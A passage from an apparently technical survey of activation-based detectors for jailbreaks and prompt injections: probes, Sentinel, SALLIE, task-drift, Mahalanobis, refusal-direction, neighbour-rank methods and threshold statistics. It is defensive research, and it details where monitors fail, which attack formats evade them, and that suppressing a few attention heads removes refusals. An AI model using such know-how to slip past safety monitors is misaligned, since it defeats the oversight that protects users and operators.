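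Using the highest value means that every window adds a chance of a false alarm. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely crossing the threshold, and the windows are independent, a prompt with a million windows has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 chance of at least one false alarm, or about 63%. Cutting that to 1% would require a chance of about one in 100 million per window. Neighbouring windows actually share nine of their ten tokens, so false crossings would tend to cluster and the real risk for the whole prompt would be lower. On Gemini, one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the mean probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

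Training on long prompts also helps, but for Kramár and colleagues it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. They also trained 100 copies of each probe design from different random starting points and kept the copy that did best on validation prompts, which lowered the test error by a median of only 0.003. The gap between the plain mean probe and the best design was 0.039, so it makes sense to work on the combining rule first.

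### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A probe can also run while the model writes its reply, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic later tried a version on live traffic. They trained the probe on synthetic exchanges generated from rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The labels marked harmful content rather than manipulation.

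Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token. Suppose two chemistry conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. The ordinary loss pushes the probe's score on that paragraph towards 1 in the weapon conversation and towards 0 in the other, so the score settles near 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the points where the score is high. If z(t) is the score at token t, its share of the loss is

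weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), where the sum runs over all scored tokens u

They set τ, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores, to 1. Suppose the probe gives scores of −4, −4 and +4 at three points in a harmful exchange. The ordinary average loss is 2.68, nearly all of it from the first two points, but the weighted loss is 0.02. For the same scores in a harmless exchange, weighting raises the loss from 1.35 to 4.02. Weighting therefore lets the probe give low scores until the harm appears, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which in use would be enough to cut off the reply.

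Smoothing the probe's scores keeps one odd hidden state from stopping a reply that may have thousands of tokens. During training, z(t) is the average of the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so a high value requires fairly consistent evidence. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number between tokens. Much longer windows made detection worse.

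The test data came from about 7,000 attempts by human testers to obtain weapons information. None of the testers had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, weighting and smoothing each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

The best probe joined the hidden states from all layers into one list, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

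### Sentinel

Extra layers probably help because different layers miss different attacks. Liu and colleagues found such differences when they altered harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as adding role-play or an unrelated cheerful sentence. In Qwen3-4B, when a prompt began with a statement that its content was fictional, probes on early layers usually still detected the harm, but probes on the final layers mostly missed it.

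Sentinel, a detector presented at USENIX Security in 2026, uses a small set of layers with different weaknesses. Its developers first train a probe on each layer and keep the layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts well. They then record how each layer's probe scores the altered prompts. Starting with the most accurate layer, they add another only if its pattern of scores differs enough from those of the layers already chosen. On Llama-3.1-8B, this selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A final classifier takes the joined hidden states from those layers. The paper calls this classifier logistic regression in one place and a small neural network in another, so anyone reproducing the work would need to check the code.

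The training data was narrow, consisting of 1,000 sexual prompts and 1,000 short, AI-written sentences about happy home life. It contained no jailbreaks, and Liu and colleagues used the altered prompts only to choose layers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel reached an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.98 on three collections of harmful prompts aimed at image generators, some of them disguised to pass filters. Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.52 and 0.83 on the same collections. On a separate jailbreak benchmark, Sentinel scored 0.91, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for three other detectors that use a model's internals. Liu and colleagues describe this benchmark as 5,000 jailbreak prompts and report that their probes flagged 91.1% of them, so the 0.91 appears to be a detection rate that doesn't account for false alarms.

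On a fourth collection, which mixes tweets with other harmful and neutral text, Sentinel was no more accurate than flagging every text would have been. Its accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.843. Its precision of 0.849 and recall of 0.991 imply that about 84% of the texts were harmful and that it flagged roughly 96% of the harmless ones. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless texts, it caught 25% of the harmful ones. The training data probably explains much of this, because every harmless example described a pleasant home and none was an ordinary tweet.

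### SALLIE

Some hidden-state classifiers keep their training examples and compare new prompts with them. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses this approach to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. At each layer, the detector takes the last token's hidden state and finds the most similar training examples. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious, so four out of five gives 0.8. SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. For text on the small open model Phi-3.5, it used five neighbours, the first 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65.

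The training set was much broader than Sentinel's, with about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. The malicious ones included about 10,000 text injections, 1,700 text jailbreaks, 6,000 image jailbreaks and 2,000 image injections. The neighbours for every model came from the same pool of text and images. The table shows the test results after Azov and colleagues tuned the settings for each model.

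| Model | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | Harmless text flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |

The text results are fairly weak given the amount of training data. SALLIE missed at least a quarter of the test injections on every model, even though they were different examples from the same collection as the training injections. The image results varied greatly between models. Azov and colleagues suggest that differences in safety training could be one reason, but the models also differ in size, architecture and original training data.

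Averages can also hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of image injections from one source and none of the 140 from another, Astra. Azov and colleagues had put the Astra prompts into images with a layout absent from the training data. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 140 Astra injections.

The results also depended on token position. When Azov and colleagues averaged hidden states over the whole input, the detector flagged more than 80% of harmless texts on both models they tried. But on Gemma-3, averaging caught 76% of the Astra images that the last-token version missed, so both versions are worth testing for systems that take images.

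SALLIE doesn't require the model to generate text, but comparing an input with tens of thousands of stored examples takes longer than applying a linear probe. With full-length hidden states, an image check took between 0.5 and 2 seconds, depending on the model. Azov and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 Mini to judge each input, and its overall F1 score was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for SALLIE on Phi-3.5.

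### Detecting an injection from a change in hidden states

To recognise an injection, a probe that reads only one hidden state has to infer the user's task and the conflict with it from the same numbers. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, made the comparison explicit. They recorded the last token's hidden state after the model had processed only the user's task, and again after it had processed the task together with the outside text. They then subtracted one from the other:

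change = h(task and outside text) − h(task)

A logistic regression probe classifies this change. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, an ordinary page adds information for the summary, while a page that also contains an instruction to translate the text adds a second task. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the model's departure from the user's original task "task drift". For both readings, they wrapped the input in a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, but they later found that the template might be unnecessary.

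The injected tasks in the training data were harmless trivia questions, language exercises and everyday instructions placed inside encyclopedia paragraphs. The researchers deliberately left out jailbreaks and malicious requests, but the test set included both, along with phrases telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. At the best layer, the probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of six open models of the time. Since the probe couldn't have memorised the attacks, this is good evidence that it had learned something about instructions in general.

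The classifier's accuracy depends on which layer's hidden states it uses. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared documents containing a direct request, such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?", with documents that raised the same question naturally and answered it. On a small Phi-3 model, a classifier using the early layers barely distinguished the two (AUROC about 0.6), while the AUROC was 0.99 or higher from the middle layer onwards.

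The probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder internal collection of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, several languages, code and subtler injections. A commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. The probe reached 0.989 after retraining on such data.

The method treats any instruction in outside text as a violation, even a harmless one. This suits a search tool, where the model should never follow instructions in the documents. It could cause many false alarms in an email assistant, because ordinary emails often contain requests to their human readers.

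Later work also used hidden states to detect injections in agents that take many steps. Dong and colleagues' probes do this without subtracting an earlier hidden state.

Kale and Vishwanath largely corrected the false alarms they had found in such probes by changing the training data. For each attack in one common format, they added what they call a clean twin, taken from the same point in a run without the injection, and a look-alike that kept the formatting but replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice. The attacks came from all six templates in the AgentDojo benchmark, and some appeared again as plain text without their formatting.

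In familiar applications, the median share of clean twins flagged fell from 80% to 17%, and the share of look-alikes flagged fell from 98% to 11%. The new probe still caught 96% of plain-text attacks. Part of the improvement came from a better method of fitting the probe, so Kale and Vishwanath also added each kind of example separately while keeping the method fixed. Adding twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%, so the clean examples need to come from the same points as the attacks. Adding look-alikes fixed most of the formatting problem but left 37% of twins flagged.

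They also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the latest tool output. With the same improved data, it distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did, though it caught fewer plain-text attacks. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts within each application, which may make its attacks easy to recognise from the text alone. This comparison takes little effort, and builders should run it before attributing a probe's results to the model's hidden states.

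## Scoring a prompt by comparison with known prompts or known directions

A trained probe may miss an attack unlike anything in its training data, and working jailbreaks can be hard to collect. Out of roughly 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, Yin and colleagues found only 40 in which the model refused the original request but answered the disguised version. Some detectors don't need example jailbreaks. They measure how far a prompt's hidden states are from those of known prompts, or how closely the states match a direction linked to refusal. Papers often call these methods zero-shot or training-free, but most still use labelled harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones to build the reference or set the threshold.

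### Distance from harmless prompts

To measure how unusual a prompt is, a builder can average the hidden states of many harmless prompts and calculate how far the new prompt lies from that average. Straight-line distance works poorly here, because some numbers in a hidden state vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, corrects for both:

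d(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

Here h is the new prompt's hidden state, μ is the average over harmless prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 across harmless prompts. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because harmless prompts rarely have one number high and the other low. In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues used this distance on the hidden states of image classifiers to detect unfamiliar and manipulated images.

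The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for a language model. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A sample of n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so 800 harmless prompts would have no variation in at least 3,297 of the 4,096 directions. The matrix estimated from them would have no inverse, and the builder could not calculate the distance.

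Adding prompts to the sample helps only slowly. Suppose the hidden states followed a normal distribution and the builder had 8,192 harmless prompts, twice the number of dimensions. The average squared distance would still be about twice as large for new harmless prompts as for those in the sample, because the matrix also fits chance variation in the sample. A threshold based on the sample would therefore flag almost every new harmless prompt.

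One remedy, called shrinkage, mixes the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

Σ′ = (1 − λ)Σ + λsI

In this formula, s is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the ranking of prompts is the same as with straight-line distance, so the builder chooses λ to set how much of the correction to keep. Another remedy is to keep only the few hundred directions in which harmless prompts vary most, but the signs of an attack may lie in a dropped direction.

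Scoring by distance also assumes that harmless prompts form one cluster. Real ones include code, recipes and letters in dozens of languages, so their average may lie in a gap between clusters. Even so, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* notes that distance-based methods detect simple handwritten jailbreaks almost perfectly, including DAN, a well-known role-play prompt for early ChatGPT.

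### Similarity to a refusal direction

A single direction is much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. When they removed the resulting direction from the model's hidden states, the model largely stopped refusing. A detector can measure how strongly a new prompt activates such a direction.

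Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, applied this idea to models that take images as well as text. Their detector compares the last token's hidden state h with a vector r that represents refusals, such as replies beginning "Sorry" or "I cannot":

similarity = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The detector calculates it at layers that respond to unsafe prompts and flags the prompt if the similarity is above a threshold.

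HiddenDetect works only if a jailbreak leaves the hidden states pointing partly towards refusal, which depends on the attack and the model. In the Manifold Trajectory Kinetics paper's tests on text, its AUROC was 0.99 against GCG on Mistral-7B but 0.43 against a persuasion attack on Llama-2-7B. It was 0.09 against the SAA attack on Llama-3-8B, which means HiddenDetect usually rated the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the jailbreak. It did better on the vision-language models for which Jiang and colleagues designed it, with average AUROCs of 0.93 on LLaVA and 0.88 on Qwen-VL.

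### Harm signals that survive a jailbreak

Yin and colleagues examined which parts of a model still respond to harm during a successful jailbreak. The attention step in each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and each add something to the hidden state. For each head, they measured how much its output contributed to the refusal direction. They then compared requests the model had refused with successful jailbreaks of the same requests.

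In the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, 80 heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests and responded to the jailbreaks much as they did to the plain requests. Another 21 heads, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less to refusal under attack, while a further 17, mainly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more. Llama-2-7B had a similar pattern.

To test whether the weakened heads mattered, Yin and colleagues suppressed them while the model processed plain harmful requests. Suppressing eight heads in Llama-3-8B raised the share of requests it answered from about 0% to 95%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to only 4%. In Llama-3-70B, a similar effect required suppressing about 40 heads. A small part of the model can therefore determine whether it refuses, while other parts continue to respond to the harmful content.

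The heads that responded more strongly under attack are weaker evidence that the model still represents the harm than the 80 stable heads are. Yin and colleagues traced the activity of the more responsive heads to individual words and found that the increase came from the jailbreak's wrapper, not the harmful request inside it. The same wrapper around a harmless request might therefore activate these heads too.

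The detector built on these findings measures the contribution s of each component of the model to the refusal direction. It rescales this using the component's average μ and standard deviation σ on harmless prompts, then averages the m highest results:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Z = (1/m) × (sum of the m highest values of z)

Suppose five components have z values of 6, 4, 3, 0.5 and −2. The average of all five is 2.3, but with m = 3 the score is the average of the three highest, 4.3, so components that an attack has suppressed don't cancel out those that still respond. The method uses labelled harmful and harmless prompts to select components and a labelled validation set to choose the threshold, although it trains no classifier. The best m ranged from 38 of 952 components in Gemma-2-27B to 875 of 1,055 in Llama-3-8B, so a builder cannot copy the setting from one model to another.

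On Llama-3-8B the detector's average F1 score over ten test sets was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. On Llama-2-7B the average was 0.752. Three of the ten sets focus on attacks, and one of them, SALAD-Bench, has about two-fifths of all the examples. The detector scored 0.985 on SALAD-Bench with Qwen-7B but 0.649 with Llama-2-7B, so harm signals remain easier to detect under attack in some models than in others.

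### Gradient scores

Two detectors from 2024 used gradients, which show how a result would change if the model's weights or inputs changed slightly. GradSafe calculates the gradient that would train the model to begin its reply with "Sure". It then measures the cosine similarity between this gradient and those for a few known unsafe prompts:

score = cos( gradient for this prompt, average gradient for unsafe prompts )

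GradSafe compares prompts using only the weights that respond most consistently to unsafe ones. It assumes that a jailbreak would push these weights in the same direction as a plain harmful request.

Gradient Cuff samples several replies to estimate how often the model refuses a prompt, then checks how steeply that rate changes when it slightly alters the prompt's numerical representation. Its developers expected steeper changes for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. This takes much more computation than reading the model's hidden states. On Qwen-7B, Yin and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 0.741 for Gradient Cuff and 0.856 for their own detector.

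### Neighbour ranks across layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, published in June 2026, compares a prompt with individual known prompts instead of an average. The builder collects a reference bank of harmless and plainly harmful prompts and stores the last token's hidden state for each one at every layer. For a new prompt, the detector sorts the whole bank by distance at each layer and records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank:

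rank score at a layer = average rank of the k nearest harmless prompts

The table shows an invented example in which the bank contains four harmless prompts (H1 to H4) and four harmful ones (M1 to M4), the model has three layers, and k is 2.

| Layer | Ordinary question: bank sorted by distance | Rank score | Jailbreak: bank sorted by distance | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | H2, H4, M3, H1, H3, M1, M4, M2 | 1.5 | M2, M1, M4, H3, M3, H1, H4, H2 | 5 |
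| Middle | H2, M3, H4, H1, H3, M1, M4, M2 | 2 | M1, M2, M3, M4, H3, H1, H2, H4 | 5.5 |
| Deep | H4, H2, H1, M3, H3, M1, M2, M4 | 1.5 | H1, H3, M2, H4, M1, H2, M4, M3 | 1.5 |

In the shallow layer, the two harmless prompts nearest to the jailbreak rank fourth and sixth, so the score is 5. From the shallow layer to the deep layer, the ordinary question scores 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the jailbreak scores 5, 5.5 and 1.5. Both score 1.5 in the deep layer, so a detector that used only that layer could not distinguish them.

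An isolation forest then judges how unusual the sequence is. It consists of many decision trees built from the sequences of harmless prompts. Each tree repeatedly picks a random layer and a random cutting point, dividing the sequences into smaller groups. Unusual sequences tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. The anomaly score is

score = 2^(−e/c)

where e is the average number of cuts for this sequence and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. The published version builds each tree from 512 sequences, which makes c about 11.6. A sequence that takes 4 cuts scores 0.79 and one that takes 12 scores 0.49. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, the builder sets the threshold at the score that 5% of harmless prompts exceed.

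Ranks avoid some problems of the Mahalanobis distance. They require no covariance matrix, and they stay the same if every distance in a layer doubles. A harmless prompt in a rare language may be far from the whole bank, but it can still get a low rank score if the bank's harmless prompts are slightly closer to it than the harmful ones. The method assumes, however, that a jailbreak is closer to harmful prompts than to harmless ones in at least some layers.

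The standard bank has 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, and k is 10. For a model the size of Llama-3-8B, the bank stores about 210 million numbers, or 420 megabytes at 16 bits each. In tests with three attacks on Llama-2-7B, the average AUROC was 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind and 0.938 with 800, but it fell slightly to 0.906 with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with either of two other common anomaly detectors lowered the average to 0.878 or 0.814.

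The main comparison covered ten attacks on each of four older open models. None of the attacks targeted the detector. The table gives the average AUROC on each model and the lowest AUROC for any attack on any model. SelfDefend uses a separate language model to judge the prompt.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour ranks | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.835 |
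| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.618 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.088 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 | 0.012 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.187 |

The neighbour-rank results are more impressive for their consistency than for any single average. HiddenDetect and GradSafe each scored higher in a few cases but below 0.1 in others, so anyone who tested those two detectors on only one or two attacks could badly misjudge them.

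The developers state that the bank and test prompts came from different datasets, but AdvBench supplied both part of the harmful bank and the requests behind every jailbreak. This overlap probably doesn't explain the results, because banks with harmful prompts from another collection, SafeRLHF, still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on Llama-2-7B. The figures for the competing methods are less certain. Gradient Cuff had an AUROC of 0.570 against GCG on Llama-2-7B, yet in another test in the same paper it caught 90% of GCG attacks while flagging 5% of harmless prompts, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.855. The two tests used different harmless prompts, but the gap between the AUROCs is very large.

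### Training without jailbreaks

A builder can also train a classifier on harmless and plainly harmful prompts alone, in the hope that it will recognise the same harm inside a jailbreak. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, argue that ordinary hidden states are a poor input for this purpose. After attention, each layer of most current models calculates two lists of numbers, which it multiplies together position by position:

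output = c × σ(g)

The list c carries content, and each number in it is multiplied by a gate in σ(g) that lets it through or blocks it. If a number in c is 5 because the prompt is harmful but its gate is 0, the product is 0 and the signal is lost. Alert therefore trains one classifier on c and another on σ(g), both taken from the fourth layer, and combines their predictions.

Lin and colleagues looked for positions in these lists where jailbreaks resemble plain harmful requests and harmless prompts don't. Their measure is

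difference = | average for this kind of prompt − average for harmful prompts | / standard deviation for harmful prompts

If a position averages 1.0 for harmful prompts, 0.9 for jailbreaks and 0.2 for harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.4, then the jailbreak average is 0.25 standard deviations from the harmful average, and the harmless average is 2 standard deviations from it. A classifier that learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts at this position would probably recognise the jailbreaks as well.

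In Llama-3-8B, the 200 best positions in each list all had differences below 1 for jailbreaks, but many had differences above 1 for harmless prompts. None of the 200 best positions in the hidden states had a difference above 1 for either kind of prompt. Part of the lists' advantage may come from their size, since each has 14,336 numbers to pick the best 200 from, while a hidden state has only 4,096.

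Alert's accuracy and F1 score were on average at least 10% higher than the next-best detector's, across three models, three sets of harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Lin and colleagues didn't train the classifiers on jailbreaks, but they used jailbreaks from AutoDAN to choose the layer, so attack examples influenced the design. Their choice of layer may not suit other methods. The neighbour-rank detector, for example, worked better with the deeper half of the layers than with the shallower half, and best with all of them.

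### Single neurons as detectors

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic tried a detector with no training and no labelled examples (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). It used the activity of individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. To find neurons related to a kind of harm, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search went through descriptions of the neurons, the passages that activated them most and the words they made more likely.

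The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The tests only measured detection of harmful text, so they don't show how well a neuron would detect a jailbreak's disguise or an injected instruction.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs, so researchers had long doubted that single neurons could be interpreted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looked instead at what each neuron adds to the hidden state, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But a neuron with a clear output can still be a poor detector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the word "John" more likely both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its activity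 alone could not distinguish a question about hacking from one about the Bible.

### Choosing between a reference and a trained probe

Comparison methods are most useful when a team has few examples of attacks or expects new kinds, because a distance or rank score can respond to an attack that nobody has labelled. To cover a new type of harmless prompt, the builder only has to add examples to the reference bank and recalculate the scores and threshold.

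These methods can mistake unusual prompts for manipulated ones. The Mahalanobis distance is the most prone to this error because it uses no information about what attacks look like. Refusal-based scores are more likely to react to dangerous-sounding words, and the detector from Yin and colleagues flagged 58% of a difficult set of borderline harmless prompts. A trained probe can learn to pass such prompts if its training data includes enough of them.

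There is little direct evidence about which approach detects more attacks. The neighbour-rank comparison included HSF, a small classifier trained on hidden states, whose average AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across the four models. HSF reads only the last layer, so it is a weak substitute for the multi-layer probes that did best in other studies. A builder with labelled jailbreaks should train a probe that reads several layers and compare it with neighbour ranks on attacks the probe was not trained on.

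For a team with no labelled jailbreaks, neighbour ranks are the best starting point among these methods, because their results varied least between attacks. A team that already has a good probe could use a distance or rank score to find unfamiliar prompts for people to label, then add the labelled prompts to the probe's training data. For prompt injection, a probe trained on injections or on the change in hidden states is a better choice, because the tests of HiddenDetect, Alert and neighbour ranks all used jailbreaks.

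## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Any threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. Builders usually start by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, since harmless prompts are plentiful and users will tolerate only a limited number of refusals.

### From harmless traffic to a threshold

The builder scores harmless prompts that were not used to fit the detector, then sorts the scores. With 20,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 0.05%, the detector may flag ten of them, so the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. For first-token confidence, where low values are suspicious, it goes between the tenth and eleventh lowest. The detection rate is the share of a set of known attacks that the detector flags at the same threshold.

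The best prompts for setting the threshold come from the service itself, but live traffic contains some attacks, and these tend to have the highest scores. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 20,000 includes about two, which would probably be among the ten prompts above the threshold. Someone has to read the highest-scoring prompts and remove the real attacks before setting the threshold.

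A service can also set separate false-positive limits for different kinds of prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for two language models used as classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline harmless prompts. On single questions from WildChat, the rate itself could be at most 5%.

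Their first version, which had no such limits, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Human testers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If π is the share of prompts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

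share of flags that are right = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95% of those.

| | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | about 50,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.2% | 16% |
| Flags for a person sending 50 harmless prompts a day | two or three a day | one in 40 days |

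A service that refused every flagged prompt would be unusable at the higher rate. At the lower rate, most flags are still wrong, but few users would notice them, and a team could check 600 flags by hand. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of about 0.05% in deployment, but a service that runs several checks has to count the false alarms from all of them.

Catching more attacks does little to raise the share of flags that are correct. Catching all 100 would raise it from 16% to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate to 0.025% would raise it to 28%. The share also depends heavily on how common attacks are, which operators seldom know exactly. If one prompt in 100 were malicious, 95% of flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

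Many published tests use equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. In such a test, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate is right about 95% of the prompts it flags, compared with 0.2% in the example above. Precision and F1 scores from balanced tests therefore don't apply to a service where attacks are rare, but detection and false-positive rates do if the prompts are similar.

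### How many harmless prompts a threshold needs

Small samples give unreliable thresholds. If ten of 200 harmless prompts score above the threshold, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced the neighbour-rank detector, used 200 harmless prompts to set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. On 500 new harmless prompts, the false-positive rates of five detectors on two models ranged from 3% to 9%. A detector with a 9% rate has an unfair advantage in a comparison of detection rates, because its threshold is looser than the others'.

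The relative uncertainty in the false-alarm rate depends mainly on the number of false alarms observed. Ten false alarms in 20,000 harmless prompts give an observed rate of 0.05%, with an interval from 0.024% to 0.092%. Relative to the rate, that interval is about as wide as the one for ten in 200. Estimating the rate to within about a fifth takes around 100 false alarms, which at 0.05% requires 200,000 harmless prompts.

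Showing only that the rate is below some limit takes fewer. If the true rate is f, the chance that n independent harmless prompts cause no alarm is

P(no alarms) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If the true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, the chance of seeing no false alarms falls to 5% at about 6,000 prompts, so a test of that size with no false alarms supports a rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. If one false alarm occurs, the test needs about 9,500 prompts to support the same claim. A test of 200 prompts with no false alarms rules out only rates above about 1.5%.

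Kramár and colleagues used 8,283 ordinary prompts to set the thresholds of their Gemini probes and another 33,132 to test them. That is plenty for their chosen probe's false-positive rate of 0.7%. At a target rate of 0.05%, however, only four of the 8,283 prompts would score above the threshold, and the threshold's exact position would depend on those four.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. The builder learns much less from ten thousand prompts written from one template, or sent by a handful of users, than from ten thousand sent by different people. The builder also can't test a threshold on the prompts used to choose it, because it was set to give the desired number of alarms on those prompts.

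### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below 0.05% make up 1/2000 of that range, so detection at those rates contributes at most 0.0005 to the AUROC.

A detector can have a higher AUROC than another and still catch no attacks at the threshold used in deployment. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless prompt, and the other 10% get scores distributed like those of harmless prompts, for an AUROC of 0.95. Detector B scores every attack above 96% of harmless prompts but below the other 4%, for an AUROC of 0.96. If each detector's threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches none.

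Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. The next table gives the detection rate at three false-positive rates, assuming that the scores of harmless and manipulated prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Detected at 5% | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 86% |

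Under the same assumption, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.9998 to catch 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would be expected to miss nearly half the attacks it was catching if its threshold were tightened from a 5% false-positive rate to 0.05%. Actual scores can have longer tails than a normal distribution, so builders have to measure the detection rate at the threshold they intend to use.

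### Borderline harmless prompts

A threshold set on ordinary prompts can fail on borderline ones, especially if the detector reacts to trigger words. The Manifold Trajectory Kinetics paper gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It compares eight defences on such prompts, with each threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The test set contains 500 borderline prompts from OR-Bench and 500 jailbreaks produced with GCG.

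The experimenters then added borderline prompts, labelled harmless, to the training data of seven of the defences and repeated the test. The table also includes SaP, which learns the boundaries of a safe region in a model's hidden states, and SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt and checks how the model's replies change.

| Defence | Borderline prompts flagged, before | After | Jailbreaks caught, before | After |
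|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
| HSF | 32% | 27% | 38% | 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | 12% | 8% | 90% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 9% | 8% | 71% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| SaP | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
| Neighbour ranks | – | 2% | – | 95% |

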